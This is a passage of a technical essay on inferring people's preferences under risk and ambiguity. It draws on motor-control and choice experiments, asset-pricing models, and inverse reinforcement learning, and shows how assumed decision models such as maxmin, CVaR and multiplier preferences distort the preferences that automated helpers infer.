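In the driving study, the observer had to estimate the cost function and the set of priors together. Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, avoided this by setting the cost function themselves. Six people steered a virtual ball towards a target line, which it reached after one second. Random forces pushed the ball sideways, and participants could push back by moving a hand. They lost points for the ball's squared distance from the centre of the target and for the squared force they used. The researchers combined two levels of noise with two penalty rates for force, and each person made 1,400 attempts.

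A one-step version shows what they were looking for. The ball is at distance $x$ from the centre, the person applies a correction $u$, and a random push $w$ with mean zero and variance $s^2$ follows. The cost is

$$C = (x + u + w)^2 + b\,u^2$$

where $b$ is the price of force. The expected cost is $(x+u)^2 + s^2 + b\,u^2$. The noise only adds a constant, so someone who minimizes expected cost chooses $u = -x/(1+b)$ whatever the noise level. With $b = 1$, they correct half of the error.

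A risk-averse person cares about the spread of the cost as well. In the model that Nagengast and colleagues used, such a person minimizes $\theta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{C/\theta}]$, which gives extra weight to high costs. If the push is normally distributed and $\theta > 2s^2$, the best correction is

$$u = -\frac{m}{m+b}\,x, \qquad m = \frac{\theta}{\theta - 2s^2}$$

With $b = 1$ and $\theta = 10$, this person corrects 56 per cent of the error when the variance is 1 and 62.5 per cent when it is 2. So if someone corrects more strongly from the same position when the noise increases, that is a sign of risk aversion.

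Five of the six participants made significantly stronger corrections under the higher noise when the penalty for force was low, and four did when it was high. They also lost a larger share of their points to force and a smaller share to missing the target, accepting a certain loss to reduce an uncertain one. For five of the six, the degree of risk aversion estimated at one penalty level was consistent with the estimate at the other.

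Nagengast and colleagues tested several other explanations. Between noise levels, they had changed how strongly hand movements affected the ball, so people might have adjusted poorly to the change. The first 15 attempts looked alike whether or not people had just switched, but this comparison had only three people in each group. People might also have wanted the ball to meet the line at a right angle, but their corrections made right angles rarer. In simulations, visual noise and slow reactions made little difference to what a risk-neutral person would do.

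We still have to assume that people cared about the points as displayed. Someone who minded large errors more than the squared penalty implied would also correct more strongly under higher noise. People had also practised each noise level for 100 attempts before the ones that counted, so they had a good chance to learn how much the ball drifted. Risk aversion is therefore the natural explanation, but Nagengast and colleagues point out that their results could also be evidence of robust control, which requires no knowledge of the noise.

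### Robust control of movement

Engineers developed robust control for machines whose disturbances they could not describe with probabilities. The best-known form, H-infinity control, replaces the random push with one chosen by an imagined opponent, who pays a price for its size:

$$\min_u \max_w \Bigl\{ (x + u + w)^2 + b\,u^2 - \gamma^2 w^2 \Bigr\}$$

For $\gamma > 1$, the opponent's best push is $w = (x+u)/(\gamma^2 - 1)$, which always moves the ball further from the centre. The person's best correction has the same form as before, but with $m = \gamma^2/(\gamma^2-1)$. At $\gamma^2 = 5$ and $b = 1$, they correct 56 per cent of the error, the same share as the risk-averse person with $\theta = 10$ and a variance of 1. From these corrections alone, an observer could not tell whether the person knew the noise and disliked risk or knew nothing about the noise and guarded against the worst push.

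Changing the noise distinguishes the two models only if $\gamma$ stays fixed. In that case, the risk-averse person corrects more strongly when the noise is higher, while the robust person's corrections do not change. A robust model can explain the findings of Nagengast and colleagues only if $\gamma$ falls as the noise rises. This is possible, but it means that the person has learned something about the noise.

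Robust control is appealing when people face forces they have never felt before. Ueyama (2014), in *Mini-max feedback control as a computational theory of sensorimotor control*, simulated reaching movements through artificial force fields and found that a robust, mini-max controller was more stable than one that minimized expected cost.

In *Robust control in human reaching movements*, Crevecoeur, Scott and Cluff (2019) looked for the same strategy in people. In two experiments, a single unpredictable disturbance made people move faster and respond more strongly to pushes during later movements. This change reduced the effect of a push in any direction, whereas learning to counter the first disturbance would have helped only against pushes in that direction. People also tensed opposing muscles at the same time (co-contraction), which makes the arm respond more strongly to being stretched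 either way. Crevecoeur reports in *Reaching movements with robust or stochastic optimal control models* that simulations of the robust controller had predicted both the faster movements and the stronger responses.

Ambiguity is more plausible here than in the ball task, since nobody can learn a distribution from one surprise. But the formula for the risk-averse person suggests that someone who dislikes risk, and who reacts to the surprise by expecting larger disturbances in general, would also correct more strongly in every direction. Co-contraction doesn't require a worst-case model either. Berret, Verdel and colleagues (2024), in *Co-contraction embodies uncertainty*, derive it from stochastic optimal control, using a model that includes the distribution of random disturbances.

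*Different Control Strategies Drive Interlimb Differences in Performance and Adaptation* reports that people reaching through a force field moved faster and used more force with their non-dominant arm than with their dominant arm, but matched the force field less accurately. The paper interprets this as more robust control of the non-dominant arm. A person presumably wants the same thing whichever arm they use, so the difference probably reflects what each arm can do or has learned, and an observer should not attribute it to preferences.

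In *Human Steering Control Under Unpredictable Disturbances*, Liu, Cooke and colleagues (2026) had 22 people steer a moving platform along narrow, medium and wide virtual roads while random forces disturbed them. When the road widened, people kept steering as they had on the narrow road, although they could have relaxed. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people prioritize robustness. However, people also largely kept their way of steering when a wide road narrowed, where guarding against the worst case would call for more care. Habit would explain both results. A 2026 preprint on reaching, *When anticipation is not enough*, treats people as combining robust control with learning during the movement. If so, a model that assumes one fixed strategy will be wrong about some of their behavior.

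### Choosing between visible and hidden targets

None of these experiments gave people Ellsberg's choice between a known and an unknown chance. Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun (2016), in *Decision-Making under Ambiguity Is Modulated by Visual Framing*, gave the same 16 people two versions of it. In one version, people chose between two urns on a screen. The known urn showed 100 balls drawn from an even mix of red and blue, while the unknown urn showed anywhere from none to 100 of its balls. If they drew blue, they had to move their hand against an unpleasant resistance. In the trials of interest, the visible balls in the unknown urn were also evenly split, so someone who cared only about the chance of success would have been indifferent.

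The other version tested aim. People chose which of two bars to hit, and met the resistance if they missed. One bar was fully visible, while a cover hid part or all of the other. The researchers measured each person's accuracy and set the sizes so that the average chance of a hit was 50 per cent for each bar.

Thirteen of the 16 people avoided the unknown urn when it was completely hidden, and 13 preferred the bar when it was completely hidden. Eleven people avoided ambiguity in the urn task and sought it in the aiming task. In both tasks, most people's preference weakened as the researchers revealed more of the unknown option.

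The reversal came mainly from how the uncertainty looked on the screen, rather than from people being more confident when the outcome depends on their own skill. A second experiment kept the picture of the bars but had the computer decide the outcome by drawing from an urn. Most people still preferred the hidden option, even though their skill no longer affected the outcome.

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested whether people preferred a covered bar because they overestimated its size by reversing the payoffs so that smaller bars were better. If people had only misjudged the size, they should now have avoided the partly covered bar. They mostly still preferred it, which no single belief about its size can explain. When the bar was completely covered, however, most people switched to the visible one, so misjudgement may explain that case.

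The researchers also compared models of these choices. Their own model amounts to multiplier preferences in which the imagined opponent can be replaced by an ally, so it also covers people who like ambiguity. It fitted significantly better than expected utility with noisy choice. In the urn task it also beat a version of maxmin, scoring 8,139 to 8,165 on a criterion that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters (lower is better). Little can be concluded from this about maxmin in general, because the version they tested used a single adjustable prior instead of a set and was penalized for having one more parameter.

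None of the models in the study predicts such a large effect from the picture on the screen. Driving simulators also show the leader's behaviour on a screen, so a set of priors fitted in one may not describe the same driver on a real road.

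## How does the assumed model of the person change the inferred preferences?

Singh and colleagues inferred very different cost weights for driver 5 from their two models. Nobody knows driver 5's true weights, so we can't tell from the recordings which estimate is closer. We can calculate the error for the invented driver in tasks A and B, because that driver's weights are known.

### One gap, many collision weights

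Suppose the observer assumes that the driver acts on a single braking probability $q$. The earlier formula for the gap in task A then holds in both tasks, with $q$ in place of the highest prior:

$$\frac{u}{1-u} = k\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

To get the collision weight $k$, the observer has to supply $q$. For a gap of 0.6, the answers are:

| Braking probability attributed to the driver | Inferred collision weight |
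|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 |

The maxmin driver who chose this gap in task A has a collision weight of 1 and was guarding against a braking probability of 0.6. An observer who has counted how often the leader brakes will use 0.3 and infer a weight of 3.5. In general, the observer infers the true weight multiplied by the odds the driver guards against and divided by the odds the observer assumes. The resulting error can be large for rare events. If the leader brakes once in 100 steps and the driver guards against once in 10, the observer overestimates the weight by a factor of 11.

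In task B the same driver guards against a braking probability of 0 and keeps no gap. The observer infers a collision weight of 0, whatever positive $q$ they assume. So the driver seems to dread collisions in task A but not to mind them in task B. A driver with one belief and one collision weight would choose the same gap in both tasks, so the observer can tell that something in the model is wrong. An observer who saw only task A could not tell, because a weight of 3.5 fits that gap perfectly.

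Allowing for noisy choice can hide the contradiction. The single gap that best fits both observations is their average, 0.3, and the observer can attribute the deviations from it to imprecise driving. With $q = 0.3$, the observer then infers a weight of 1, which is correct, but only because this driver's priors happen to be centred on the true probability. A driver with the same collision weight and priors from 0.2 to 0.6 would choose gaps of 0.6 and 0.2, and the observer would infer a weight of 1.56. It is safer to check whether the errors depend on the task, since imprecise driving alone would not make every gap too wide in task A and too narrow in task B.

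### What the error costs

A wrong weight does not make predictions worse as long as nothing changes. In task A, a weight of 3.5 combined with a probability of 0.3 predicts a gap of 0.6, which is the gap the driver chooses. But predictions can be wrong when someone uses the weight in a new situation.

Suppose an automated car has learned the weight of 3.5 and now chooses the gap for the driver, behind a new leader that is known to brake with probability 0.1. The car picks a gap of 0.28. The driver, whose own weight is 1, would pick 0.1, because there is no ambiguity to guard against. In task A, the car's choice raises the driver's expected cost from 0.19 to 0.22, about 17 per cent. The car stays cautious after the probability becomes known because it learned the driver's caution about an unknown probability as a strong dislike of collisions.

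### Extreme risk aversion or moderate doubt

Economists have faced the same problem with the stock market. In commonly used postwar US data, shares returned about 2.3 per cent a quarter and safe assets about 0.3 per cent. The extra return divided by its standard deviation is about 0.25. How averse to risk must people be to demand that much extra return for the risk, if they know the probabilities?

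In a standard model, the largest reward per unit of risk that the market can offer is roughly $\gamma\sigma$, where $\gamma$ is the consumer's coefficient of relative risk aversion and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of consumption growth. Since $\sigma$ is only about 0.005 per quarter, $\gamma$ has to be about 50. A person with $\gamma = 50$ would give up 8.7 per cent of their consumption to avoid a coin toss that raises or lowers it by 10 per cent. With $\gamma = 1$ (logarithmic utility), they would give up 0.5 per cent.

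Thomas Tallarini showed in 2000 that a model with very high risk aversion $\gamma$ could match the returns on both shares and safe assets. Robert Lucas objected that nobody had inferred values of 50 or 100 from people's portfolios, their insurance deductibles or the wages of risky jobs.

Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, offered another reading of the number. Their consumer has logarithmic utility and multiplier preferences, with a reference distribution for consumption growth. In this setting, the model makes the same predictions as Tallarini's if

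$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{1}{(1-\beta)\,\theta}$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor and $\theta$ is the penalty on departures from the reference distribution. With $\beta = 0.995$, a risk aversion of 50 becomes a $\theta$ of about 4.

A $\theta$ of 4 is hard to judge by introspection, so Barillas and colleagues ask how easily a statistician could distinguish the reference distribution from the worst case that the consumer guards against. The *detection-error probability* is the chance that the statistician picks the wrong one using the available data. It ranges from 0, where the statistician always picks correctly, to 50 per cent, where the data don't help.

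QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture on the paper, computes this for 235 quarters of data. At a detection-error probability of 10 per cent, the worst case lowers expected consumption growth from 0.495 to 0.411 per cent a quarter. An observer who assumed the consumer knew the probabilities would infer a $\gamma$ of 34. This much doubt accounts for about two thirds of the observed reward for risk. Accounting for all of it requires a detection-error probability of about 3 per cent.

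QuantEcon describes the consumer's fears as moderate and difficult to dismiss. That description is fair at 10 per cent but generous at 3 per cent, because almost 59 years of data would usually be enough to rule out a worst case that far from the reference. Still, it is much easier to believe that people worry about growth being 0.37 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent than that they would pay 8.7 per cent to avoid the coin toss.

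The detection-error probability is also more stable than $\gamma$ across models of consumption. Tallarini considered a second model, in which consumption returns to a steady trend after each shock. The lecture's text gives the required $\gamma$ for this model as about 75, though its formulas imply about 245. Either way, the inferred risk aversion depends heavily on the assumed model, but the required detection-error probability is about 3 per cent in both models.

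The two readings of $\gamma$ lead to different policy advice. With doubts at the 10 per cent level, the consumer would give up 8.9 per cent of consumption to swap the uncertain path for a steady one with the same average. If $\gamma$ measures risk aversion, eliminating ordinary economic fluctuations is worth the full 8.9 per cent. If it measures doubt, eliminating fluctuations that the consumer understands is worth only 0.25 per cent, and the rest is what they would give up to remove the doubt. A government that mistook doubt for risk aversion would make the same mistake as the automated car, and would overestimate the value of eliminating fluctuations.

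Assuming expected utility can also produce implausible estimates when the observer extends them to larger stakes. Singh and colleagues cite Matthew Rabin's theorem that, under expected utility, slight risk aversion over moderate costs implies unrealistically strong risk aversion over large ones. An observer who uses curved utility to explain a driver's caution about small delays could therefore badly overestimate the driver's caution about crashes.

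### How much error a method can tolerate

Every model of a person is wrong to some extent, so it matters how much the model's errors distort the inferred preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied this for the most common models of behaviour, including perfectly optimal choice and the noisy choice described earlier (Boltzmann rationality). They derived exact conditions under which the observed behaviour can depart from the assumed model while the error in the inferred reward stays below a chosen limit. They conclude that very mild departures can lead to very large errors.

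The formula for the gap shows one way this can happen. If an observer assumes $q = 0.3$, the inferred collision weight is 114 for a driver who keeps a gap of 0.98 and 231 for one who keeps a gap of 0.99. These gaps are almost impossible to tell apart on a road, but behind a leader that brakes with a known probability of 0.01, a driver with the first weight would keep a gap of 0.54 and a driver with the second would keep a gap of 0.70.

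An observer can also be wrong about which actions were available. If a lorry close behind keeps the driver from dropping back beyond 0.6, a gap of 0.6 shows only that the collision weight is at least as high as the formula implies. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) mentions research on this problem, but notes that there had been little work on misspecification overall, even though the standard models were well known to be wrong in most applications. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses both misspecification and the separate problem that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour even when the model is right.

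### Why more behaviour may not settle it

One could add detail to the model by hand, for example by giving the driver a set of priors, or instead learn the person's decision rule from data along with their preferences. Skalse and Abate list Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann among the researchers who have worked on the second approach. The basic obstacle is that the observer sees only behaviour, which results from preferences and a decision rule together.

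Take the driver who chooses 0.6 in task A and 0 in task B. All of the following people would do the same:

- someone with a collision weight of 1 who minimizes the worst-case expected cost over priors from 0 to 0.6;
- someone with exactly the opposite preferences, who enjoys what the first driver dislikes, but always picks the option that is worst by their own standards;
- someone who has no preferences about driving and follows a habit of keeping those gaps.

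The second person would act like the first in every other task, so further recordings can't separate them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second person either, because the two descriptions differ only in two reversed signs. The observer needs something besides behaviour, such as the assumption that people usually try to get what they want.

Few people would object to that assumption, and it rules out the driver who always picks the worst option. It doesn't determine whether a driver guards against a braking probability of 0.6 with a collision weight of 1 or a probability of 0.3 with a weight of 3.5, because both drivers are sensibly trying to get what they want. To tell them apart, the observer needs a situation in which they would act differently, like the one with a known braking probability of 0.1, or other evidence about what the driver believes.

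The driver may also be wrong about their own car. Suppose they think their brakes are worn, and therefore that being too close is twice as bad as it really is. They will choose gaps that fit a collision weight of 2. An observer who knows that the brakes are fine will infer that weight and overestimate how much the driver minds a collision.

### Robust observers

The observer, like the driver, may be unsure about the probabilities and may guard against their own worst case. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied a learner that watches an expert in one environment and then has to act in another. For example, an automated car might learn from people who drive a different car. The learner has the transition probabilities for its own environment but not for the expert's.

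They first bound the damage that this mismatch can do. Let $\pi_1$ be the behaviour the learner would pick up if the expert had acted in the learner's environment, and $\pi_2$ what it picks up from the expert's actual environment. When both are judged in the learner's environment by the true reward, their values differ by at most

$$\frac{\beta\,R_{\max}}{(1-\beta)^2}\;d$$

Here $\beta$ is the discount factor, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward in any state, and $d$ is the largest distance between the two environments' transition probabilities over all states and actions. If the environments differ only in how often the leader brakes, $d$ is twice the difference between the two braking probabilities.

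The bound is useful only for small mismatches. With $\beta = 0.9$ and rewards between $-1$ and 1, the total value of any behaviour lies between $-10$ and 10, so two behaviours can differ in value by at most 20. For braking probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 the bound is 54, which gives the learner no information. The bound falls below 20 only if the probabilities differ by less than about 0.11.

Viano and colleagues make the learner itself robust. The learner assumes that its own transition probabilities apply a share $\alpha$ of the time and that an opponent decides what happens otherwise. If $\alpha = 0.7$ and the learner puts the probability of braking at 0.3, the opponent can set it anywhere from 0.21 to 0.51. The learner looks for a reward that leads it to visit each state as often as the expert did, even with this opponent. In tests where the learner's environment differed from the expert's,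 it performed more stably than the standard method.

The mathematics is similar to that of a maxmin person, but the set represents the learner's ignorance. The expert may know their own environment perfectly and have no ambiguity to avoid. An observer who confuses the learner's ignorance with the expert's can count the same caution twice. Suppose a helper infers a collision weight of 3.5 by assuming that the driver knew the true probability of 0.3. To be safe, the helper then plans against priors from 0 to 0.6. In task A it chooses a gap of 0.84, although the driver, who was already guarding against a probability of 0.6, chose a gap of 0.6. Viano and colleagues avoid this double counting by fitting the reward and the robust behaviour together, but their method doesn't show whether the expert was cautious.

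### Should a helper respect ambiguity aversion or correct it?

Suppose a helper has correctly inferred the driver's collision weight and set of priors. It could choose the gap the driver would have chosen, or it could treat the driver's guarding against the worst case as a mistake and choose a gap using its own best estimate. If the helper has good data on the leader, it can tell the driver the probability. But if nobody knows the probability, the choice between the two gaps depends on whether ambiguity aversion is part of what the driver wants or an error in how they pursue it.

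In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), a draft of *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that ambiguity aversion is an error. They accept Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after seeing it analysed. Several of Ellsberg's respondents stood by their choices after reflection. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that people should also be shown what such choices lead to when they make several decisions in a row.

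One of their examples uses an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball, and the person can first pay a fee to win 10 if it is yellow. They then learn whether it is yellow and, if not, bet on black or red for the same prize. Consider a maxmin person who thinks every mix possible and always sticks to their plan:

- If the fee is 3, they pay it and plan to bet on red. Red and yellow together cover exactly 80 of the 120 balls, so the plan is worth 6.67 minus the fee, or 3.67.
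- If the fee is 4, they don't pay and plan to bet on black, which is worth 3.33.

After hearing "not yellow", the person has the same information and the same choice between black and red whether or not they paid the fee. Yet they bet on red if they paid and on black if they didn't. Economics teachers work hard to persuade students not to let money they have already spent affect their decisions this way.

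A person who doesn't stick to the plan, and instead updates each prior by Bayes' rule, will switch to black on hearing "not yellow", the same kind of reversal as in Ellsberg's three-colour urn. Someone who doesn't foresee the switch may pay a small fee for a bet on red or yellow and end up with a bet on black or yellow that they could have had for free. Someone who does foresee it would rather not hear the news, and in this example would give up as much as 3.33 to avoid it. A helper that respected this person's preferences would have to withhold free and accurate information from them.

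Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices as a good habit misapplied. In ordinary life, people who offer bets often know more than we do, as a used-car seller does, or can influence the odds, so it makes sense to be wary, but nobody is manipulating Ellsberg's urn. By this argument, caution would be reasonable behind a driver who brakes on purpose to claim insurance, but mistaken in Singh and colleagues' simulator, where participants knew that the leader would not react to them.

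Defenders of ambiguity aversion reply that relying on a single probability can be harder to justify than ambiguity aversion. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, imagine a health official deciding whether to give newborn babies a new vaccine. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but may cause some, and nobody knows the probabilities. Some babies will probably die either way. The official could pick a probability arbitrarily and satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but would struggle to defend the decision to the parents of those babies. Someone could even satisfy the axioms while being certain that smoking is harmless, whatever the evidence.

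Gilboa and colleagues conclude that beliefs should be supported by evidence as well as consistent with one another, and that these demands can conflict. They find the sure-thing principle very appealing but concede that maxmin violates it. They also concede that in some situations there may be no perfectly rational choice. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that the Bayesian approach doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable, but the two sides disagree about whether a set of priors is a good way to address this problem.

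Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, takes a position between them. He agrees that the usual models fail to show why Ellsberg's choices are rational, but thinks ambiguity is real and gives people good reason to depart from expected utility. He considers robust choice the rational response, and ambiguity aversion only "semi-rational". He argues that a robust choice can legitimately depend on which other options are available. This would complicate preference inference, because an observer who combines choices from different situations normally assumes that adding an option the person rejects doesn't change how they rank the others.

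Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, draw a distinction that a helper could use. A choice is objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the person that it is wrong. In their model, a choice is objectively rational when the chosen option's expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational when its lowest expected utility across those priors is at least as high as the alternative's lowest.

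A helper might then override the driver only when every prior favours the change. In task A, with a collision weight of 1 and priors from 0 to 0.6, narrowing the gap from 0.8 to 0.6 lowers the expected cost under every prior, so the helper could justify that change to anyone who accepts the range of priors. It couldn't justify narrowing the gap from 0.6 to 0.3, which lowers the expected cost only if the braking probability is below 0.45.

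That can change as evidence accumulates. Suppose the driver and the helper have watched enough of the leader's manoeuvres to agree on a range from 0.17 to 0.43. A gap of 0.3 is now better than 0.6 under every prior, so the helper has an argument that even a cautious driver should accept. But a maxmin driver with this range would choose a gap of 0.43, and 0.3 is not better than 0.43 under every prior.

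## When can behaviour separate ambiguity aversion from risk aversion?

A helper could tell the driver how often the leader brakes, if it knows. Whether the driver then wants a different gap depends on why they kept the old one. Someone who kept a gap of 0.6 in task A because they didn't know the braking probability should shorten it after learning that the probability is 0.3. Someone who already knew the probability and kept the same gap because they dislike risk has no reason to change it. Singh and colleagues see covering both people in one framework as an advantage of coherent risk measures. This helps predict the next gap, but a fitted set of priors doesn't show whether the driver chose the gap out of ignorance or a dislike of risk.

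### One cautious choice can look like one belief

From a single choice, an observer often can't tell a maxmin person from someone with one belief and no caution at all. Suppose that costs are convex in the action, that the permitted actions form a closed interval, and that the set of priors $\mathcal{P}$ is closed and convex. With $g(u)$ for the uncertain cost of action $u$, the minimax theorem then gives

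$$\min_u \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_p[g(u)] = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \min_u \mathbb{E}_p[g(u)]$$

Let $u^*$ be the maxmin choice and $p^*$ a prior that attains the maximum on the right. The expected cost of $u^*$ under $p^*$ can't exceed its worst-case cost, which is the left side. The right side is the lowest expected cost that any action achieves under $p^*$. Since the two sides are equal, $u^*$ achieves that lowest cost, and a person who believed $p^*$ could choose it too.

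In task A with a collision weight of 1, a risk-neutral driver who believes that the braking probability is $p$ chooses a gap of $p$ and expects a cost of $2p - p^2$. Over the range from 0 to 0.6, this expected cost is highest at $p = 0.6$, where it equals 0.84, the worst-case cost of the maxmin driver's gap. So a risk-neutral driver who is sure that the probability is 0.6 keeps the same gap as the maxmin driver. The belief that leads a risk-neutral driver to the maxmin gap is 0 in task B and 0.5 in the task without the added constants.

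The argument fails if the person can't mix the available options. For example, someone who acts as if the share of red balls in Ellsberg's Urn I lies between 0.4 and 0.6 will choose a 42 per cent chance of the prize from a fair wheel over both a bet on red and a bet on black. No single belief explains this choice, because under any single belief at least one colour has a 50 per cent chance or better. If they can also toss a coin to pick the colour, they will do that instead, and a belief that red has a 50 per cent chance explains the choice.

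In *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, Kuzmics (2017) concludes from Wald's theorem that a person who follows Wald's approach to statistical decisions, even using the minmax rule, may have preferences that conflict with subjective expected utility and still always choose as if they were maximizing it.

Ambiguity aversion can become detectable when the person makes several choices separately. No single belief explains gaps of 0.6 in task A and 0 in task B. As another example, suppose an asset pays 1 dollar if some event happens, and a risk-neutral trader has priors for that event ranging from 0.4 to 0.6. At a price of 0.45, the trader would lose on average by buying if the probability is 0.4, and by selling short if it is 0.6. They therefore stay out of the market at every price between 0.40 and 0.60, whereas a risk-neutral trader with one belief would be willing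 to stay out at only one price.

In *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020) credit this observation to Dow and da Costa Werlang (1992), who assumed that traders know the price when they decide. In many markets, traders instead use limit orders, which fix in advance the prices at which they will buy or sell. Greinecker and Kuzmics show that in such markets a subjective expected utility maximizer could have made all the same investments as an ambiguity-averse trader.

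A driver who plans in advance can also hedge. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the driver will face task A or task B behind the same leader, and the driver must choose both gaps before the toss. A higher braking probability raises the expected cost in task A but lowers it by more in task B, so the worst-case prior for the pair puts the braking probability at 0. The maxmin driver then chooses a gap of 0 in both tasks, as would someone certain that the leader never brakes. An observer who wants to detect whether a driver has several priors should therefore present the tasks one at a time, so that the driver cannot plan for them together.

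### Known probabilities and the worst half of cases

Adding more tasks of this kind doesn't help if the alternative explanation is CVaR under known probabilities. If only the worst share $\lambda$ of cases counts (CVaR at level $\lambda$), an event with probability $p(i)$ can make up at most $p(i)/\lambda$ of them, so

$$\text{CVaR}_\lambda(Z) = \max_q \Bigl\{ \sum_i q(i)\,Z(i) \;:\; q(i) \le \frac{p(i)}{\lambda} \text{ for each } i \Bigr\}$$

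where $q$ ranges over probability distributions. If the leader brakes with probability 0.3 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the limits are 0.6 for braking and 1.4 for holding speed. The second limit has no effect, so the braking probability under $q$ can be anything from 0 to 0.6.

This is exactly the maxmin driver's set of priors, so a driver who knows the probability and uses CVaR at level 0.5 makes the same choices as the maxmin driver in tasks A and B and any other task with the same two events. The observer could not tell the two drivers apart, even after years of records, as long as the true probability and what each driver knows about it stay the same.

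### Multiplier preferences and exponential utility

The multiplier driver also has a risk-averse double. For a given action and reference distribution $q$, the imagined opponent's tilted probabilities $p^*(s)$ are proportional to $q(s)\,e^{C(s)/\theta}$. Substituting them into the penalty gives

$$\theta R(p^* \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[C] - \theta \log \sum_s q(s)\,e^{C(s)/\theta}$$

The driver's score for the action is the expected cost under $p^*$ minus this penalty, which leaves

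$$\theta \log \sum_s q(s)\,e^{C(s)/\theta}$$

This score increases with the expected value of $e^{C/\theta}$ under $q$. The multiplier driver therefore ranks gaps exactly as a risk-averse driver would if he knew that $q$ was correct and weighted each cost $C$ as $e^{C/\theta}$. For the gap of 0.6 in task A with $\theta = 1$, the formula gives $\log 1.960 \approx 0.67$, the same net cost as before. Nagengast and colleagues used this formula for a risk-averse person steering a ball. The same equivalence allows stock-market returns to be explained by either extreme risk aversion or moderate doubt.

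Strzalecki points out that no set of bets on a single source of uncertainty can separate the two people, so he adds a second source whose probabilities they know. The person with multiplier preferences uses ordinary expected utility for the known probabilities and applies the exponential only to the unknown ones, while the risk-averse person applies it to both.

For the two drivers, the second source could be a fair wheel that imposes a cost of 1.16 with probability 0.3 and 0.36 otherwise, the same costs that a gap of 0.6 produces in task A. The multiplier driver finds the wheel as bad as a sure cost of 0.60, which is its expected cost, while the risk-averse driver finds it as bad as a sure cost of 0.67. If they can choose between the wheel and a sure cost of 0.64, the multiplier driver chooses the wheel and the risk-averse driver chooses the sure cost.

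Strzalecki extends the theory to two sources that both lack known probabilities. An observer can then learn whether the person is more averse to one source than to the other. For example, if drivers are more cautious about an unfamiliar leader than about their own car's brakes, a single curve over costs can't explain both levels of caution.

Multiplier preferences obey the sure-thing principle, the axiom Strzalecki uses to distinguish them from the other variational preferences. So if a person treats a draw from Ellsberg's three-colour urn as one source of uncertainty, multiplier preferences can't produce the usual choices, but maxmin can.

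### Changes that separate the explanations

Five drivers show how the observer can make progress. All have a collision weight of 1, and each cell gives the gap in task A followed by the gap in task B:

| Driver | At first | After an announced probability of 0.3 | With all costs divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, priors from 0 to 0.6 | 0.60, 0 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60, 0 |
| CVaR at level 0.5, knows the 0.3 | 0.60, 0 | 0.60, 0 | 0.60, 0 |
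| Multiplier, reference 0.3, $\theta = 1$ | 0.53, 0.01 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.33, 0.22 |
| Exponential utility, knows the 0.3 | 0.53, 0.01 | 0.53, 0.01 | 0.33, 0.22 |
| Single mistaken belief of 0.6 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.60 |

**Announcing the probabilities** is the most direct test. If the driver believes the announcement, the set of priors shrinks to 0.3, and a driver who is only ambiguity-averse moves to a gap of 0.3 in both tasks. The gaps of a driver who already knew the probability don't change. Many people may be averse to both risk and ambiguity. For example, a driver whose gaps move from 0.60 and 0 to 0.375 and 0.125 now acts like someone who knows the probability and uses CVaR at level 0.8. The remaining difference between the two gaps reflects risk aversion, provided the announcement didn't also change the driver's attitude to risk.

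But a driver who doesn't change the gap may distrust the announcement. The observer can check this by using another leader that brakes with probability 0.1 and announcing that figure too. The driver who uses CVaR at level 0.5 should now keep a gap of 0.2 in task A, because braking can make up at most a fifth of the worst half. A maxmin driver who ignores announcements would still keep a gap of 0.6.

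**Moving the bad outcome to another event**, as between tasks A and B, identifies the driver with a single mistaken belief, because that driver's gap doesn't change. It doesn't separate the maxmin driver from the one who uses CVaR. To separate them, the observer can add an event whose probability the person knows. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, describe such a case for investors. There are three possible states, each with a security that pays out only in that state. State 2 has a known probability of 1/3, but the investors don't know how the remaining 2/3 is split between states 1 and 3.

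An investor with logarithmic utility has 120 tokens to spend, and guards against any probability of state 1 between 1/6 and 1/2. Under two sets of prices, this investor would buy the following:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in the first budget | 1 | 1.25 | 4 |
| Securities bought | 20 | 32 | 15 |
| Prices in the second budget | 4 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Securities bought | 15 | 32 | 20 |

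In the first budget, the investor holds more of the security for state 2 than of the cheaper one for state 1. Under a single prior, that makes sense only if state 1 is less likely than state 2, which has probability 1/3. By the same reasoning, the choice in the second budget implies that state 3 also has a probability below 1/3. But the probabilities of states 1 and 3 must add up to 2/3. As Dembo and colleagues explain, these choices therefore rule out any form of risk aversion under a single prior, as long as the investor prefers a higher chance of a larger payoff.

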